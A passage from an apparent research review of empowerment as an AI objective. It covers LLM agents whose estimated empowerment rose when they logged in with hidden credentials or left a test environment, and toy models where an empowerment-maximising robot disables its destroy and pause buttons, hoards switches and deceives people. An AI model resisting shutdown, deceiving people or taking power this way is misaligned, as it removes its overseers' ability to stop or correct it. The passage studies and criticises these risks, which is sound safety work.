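They measured what they call effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's action gives about a later state when the agent behaves as it normally does. Polani's measure is the channel capacity, which uses the best possible choice of action frequencies instead. An agent with two working buttons that always presses the left one has 1 bit of empowerment but 0 bits of effective empowerment. An agent that always took the same route to power could therefore have very low effective empowerment.

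In two text-based games where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, their estimates correlated strongly with the calculated values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Agents that reasoned step by step before acting had more influence, and in a grid world the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits without that reasoning. On simulated websites, agents with higher estimates also tended to earn more reward in three of the four domains.

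Song and colleagues present one experiment as a case study of power-seeking. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The average estimated empowerment was 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimate can. The method thus identified when an agent gained access, without prior information that logins mattered, which could be useful for monitoring.

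A model's mistakes can also raise its estimated empowerment. On tasks in a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, often for the real Reddit. Its estimated empowerment was high although it did the tasks badly. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, smaller models had higher estimates because they made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

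None of this shows an agent seeking power for its own sake, or even seeking more than its task required. GPT-4o had to log in to do its task, and Song and colleagues say that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking. The models they tested are also considerably less capable than those of late 2026. A test of power-seeking would have to let an agent finish its task without extra access and see whether it took that access anyway.

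## Whether making AI maximise human empowerment removes the danger

The robot in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* acts to raise its own empowerment and two quantities that concern the person near it. An AI with such a goal has a reason to protect people's options. It may also have a reason to gather power, since power helps with almost any goal, including this one.

### The robot that blocks the laser

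The first of these quantities is human empowerment. To raise it, the robot chooses the action that leaves the person, rather than itself, most empowered. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot, which can block the beam. When the person is close to the laser, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam, so the robot goes there. It also avoids standing right beside the person, where it would be in the way.

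When the robot is far from the person, its position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, so maximising that empowerment doesn't bring the robot back. Salge and Polani therefore add transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that maximises transfer empowerment stays where the person can affect it and responds to them consistently. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, which gave the person control over where it went. People could learn such responses and use gestures as commands.

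The companion in the 2016 dungeon game used transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, measuring its own influence on the player. Salge and Polani prefer to measure the human's influence on the robot, for two reasons. First, one agent's influence on another depends partly on how the other reacts, and a robot can make its own reactions more reliable but should not expect a person to do the same. Second, rewarding the robot for its influence on the person would encourage it to take control of shared variables away from that person.

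The robot needs to recognise people and know what they can do and perceive, which Salge and Polani admit is hard. It is also limited by how far ahead it looks. With a horizon of a few steps, it might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would miss the benefit of restrictions that help only much later, such as environmental laws.

Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would make the other two motives unnecessary. A robot maximising human empowerment alone would keep itself working, because a broken robot cannot help anyone later, and would respond to people, because this extends their influence. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let all the robots on Earth be destroyed. Asimov's laws, read strictly, require it to let the robots be destroyed. A robot maximising human empowerment over a long horizon might scratch the person instead, because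 losing every robot would reduce people's future options far more than a scratch would.

Salge and Polani present this as a natural way to balance the three motives. It is also a case of instrumental convergence, since the robot preserves itself in order to serve a goal that counts only human options. The higher it estimates its own usefulness, the more harm it would accept to survive.

### Helping without guessing goals

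Other researchers took up human empowerment because it lets a machine help people without knowing what they want. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020), which Polani co-authored, estimated it by simulating random actions. *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) instead used effective empowerment, which a neural network can learn to estimate in larger environments.

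Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They reason that a programmer writing routine code has little empowerment because anyone could predict what comes next. They trained the assistant to complete the predictable part and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real choice. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. The result is evidence that the objective is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the objective is safe, because the method uses predictability as a stand-in for empowerment and the assistant can only suggest text.

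### Counting attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have examined what a more capable system might do with such an objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they test their approach in a small simulation, and in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive more of it from axioms.

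They replace channel capacity because it measures a person's influence whether or not the person can use it to get what they want. Their measure of the power of a person *h* in a state *s* is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

A goal *g* is a set of states of the world that the person might want to reach. The term *C* is the probability that the person would reach it, discounted for delay, given how the robot expects people with that goal to behave. The sum covers a wide range of possible goals, and the robot does not estimate which of them the person has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable control counts for more than a gamble, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. A person who can reach any one of *k* goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ *k* bits of power.

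That is also the person's empowerment in a deterministic world, but the two measures can differ sharply when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a person can choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin leads to two outcomes that the other can't produce. Their empowerment is 1 bit, because the outcome shows which coin they chose. But they can't make any particular outcome more than ½ likely, so their power is log₂(4 × (½)²), or 0 bits.

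The new measure also overcomes the objection to Cannell about a box that encrypts a person's actions. If the box uses a code the person can't break to map 1,024 possible inputs to 1,024 different outcomes, the person has 10 bits of empowerment. But they have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the outcome they want, so with ζ = 2 their power under the new measure is −10 bits.

Because *C* depends on how people really choose, the robot has reason to allow for their mistakes. It would not offer someone an overwhelming number of options, which an empowerment maximiser might do. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a patient person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and the robot asks for confirmation once before obeying.

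### Why the robot disables its destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that controls whether two buttons work. One button pauses the robot, which the person can later restart, and the other destroys it. The person can attain more goals while the robot is running, but a working button also gives them another option.

Take a person with 3 bits of power with the robot's help and 2 bits without it, which means eight attainable goals or four. Each working button adds one goal, as in the 2025 paper. In each step, the robot expects a 1% chance that the person will pause it, if they can, and a 1% chance that they will destroy it. With simple parameter values, the robot counts a cost at every step of 1 divided by the number of attainable goals, and minimises the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham's formulas give:

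| Working buttons | Goals while the robot runs | Goals while it is paused | Goals after its destruction | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | – | – | 12.5 |
| Pause only | 9 | 5 | – | 11.2 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 4 | 17.5 |

The robot therefore leaves the pause button on and disables the destroy button. A pause reduces the person's power only slightly, because the person in this model nearly always restarts the robot at the next step, whereas destruction reduces it permanently. The robot would leave the destroy button working only if it expected the person to use it less than once in about 1,200 steps. In the 2026 description, each button adds a full bit instead of one goal, which changes the totals but not their order.

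The pause button is less secure than this suggests. If the robot raised the person's power to 10 bits, a pause would remove about a thousand goals, while the button would still add only one. The total penalty would be 0.29 with a working pause button and 0.10 without, so the robot would disable both. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot that considers itself very empowering may refuse to be paused. This is a serious weakness, because the most capable systems would be the hardest to stop.

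The model also assumes that the robot actually helps. It leaves out the possibility that a robot wrongly believes it is helping, which is when people would most need a destroy button. Such a robot also wouldn't treat an attempt to destroy it as a sign that something was wrong, because it forms no beliefs about what the person wants.

A robot with this objective would also protect people from their own choices. In another example from the 2025 paper, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. For a person with 100 attainable goals, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million per step. JenniferRM's objection to Cannell, about a person who chooses to die after 500 good years, therefore also applies to the new measure.

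### Power and deception as by-products

A robot whose only goal is to increase human power can still end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot opening a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot hands over the switches people can read and opens the next box at once, because handing over switches they couldn't use would only cause delay. If each box holds ten switches and people can read four, after five boxes people have 20 switches and the robot has 30.

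The robot does not operate its own switches unless this helps the person, for example by making the next box available. But if some switches could destroy the world, it would be dangerous for even a well-meaning robot to keep them. Heitzig and Potham have the robot maximise "softly", usually taking the best action but sometimes a worse one. At some point the risk of pressing a destructive switch by mistake outweighs the benefit of opening another box. The robot then has reason to stop, though it might still open another box by mistake.

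The robot might also deceive people. In another example, two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one defects, that person succeeds for certain and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance. When they predict each other correctly, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. The robot prefers this outcome because it raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 3/4 for the person who would otherwise have cooperated alone.

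Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase human power according to the metric, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. They also consider it debatable whether a robot's growing power is a problem if human power grows with it. This reply relies too much on the metric. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation partly because they expect the metric to miss important aspects of power. If it does miss them, or if the robot's model of the world is wrong, the wrong party controls the 30 switches.

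Heitzig and Potham propose two changes. The first penalises the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. This would discourage the deception in the example, but it would not cover false beliefs about other things, such as whether the robot is safe. The second makes the robot plan as though it might break down or start working against people. That should discourage it from making people dependent on it, so they would lose less when they pause or destroy it. The second change seems more promising, though Heitzig and Potham have not shown how large its effect would be.

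The evidence for all of this comes from toy models and one small grid world. In the grid world, a locked door blocked a simulated human, and the robot did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This demonstrates helpfulness well, but the robot had no off switch to disable, and there was no second person whose options it could reduce. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, does not test these predictions either, because it measures something other than channel capacity.

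### People the AI is not assisting

An AI that raises one person's empowerment may lower someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in 25-cell grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

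| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost when the assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective rewarded harming the bystander. In one layout, an empowerment-maximising assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

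Maximising empowerment did less harm than inferring goals, and the difference was significant for the two more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because it assumed, when calculating the user's empowerment, that the bystander moved at random. If so, the 27% figure depends on that simplification. An assistant that modelled the bystander accurately might find that freezing them raised the user's empowerment by making the user's surroundings more predictable.

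Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's helped only partly. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, while the user reached fewer goals overall.

A plain sum ignores who has the power. Heitzig and Potham instead combine individual power in a way that gives most weight to the people who have least:

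$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful people. Suppose a robot could raise a user from 3 bits to 4 by lowering a bystander from 2 bits to 1. The sum is 5 bits either way, but with ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's aggregate falls from 1.42 to 0.83, so their robot would refuse. It would also refuse to take away a person's last binary choice, lowering them from 1 bit to 0, no matter how much this would help one other person who started with 1 bit.

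This protection weakens as more people benefit. If three people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, the robot would take away one person's last choice as soon as the other two could each have more than 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that a higher ξ maintains the protection when more people gain, but protecting one person's last choice when a million others gain would take a ξ of about 20. At that setting, the robot would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. Neither Heitzig and Potham nor Yang and colleagues have tested this aggregate on the layouts where bystanders lost empowerment.
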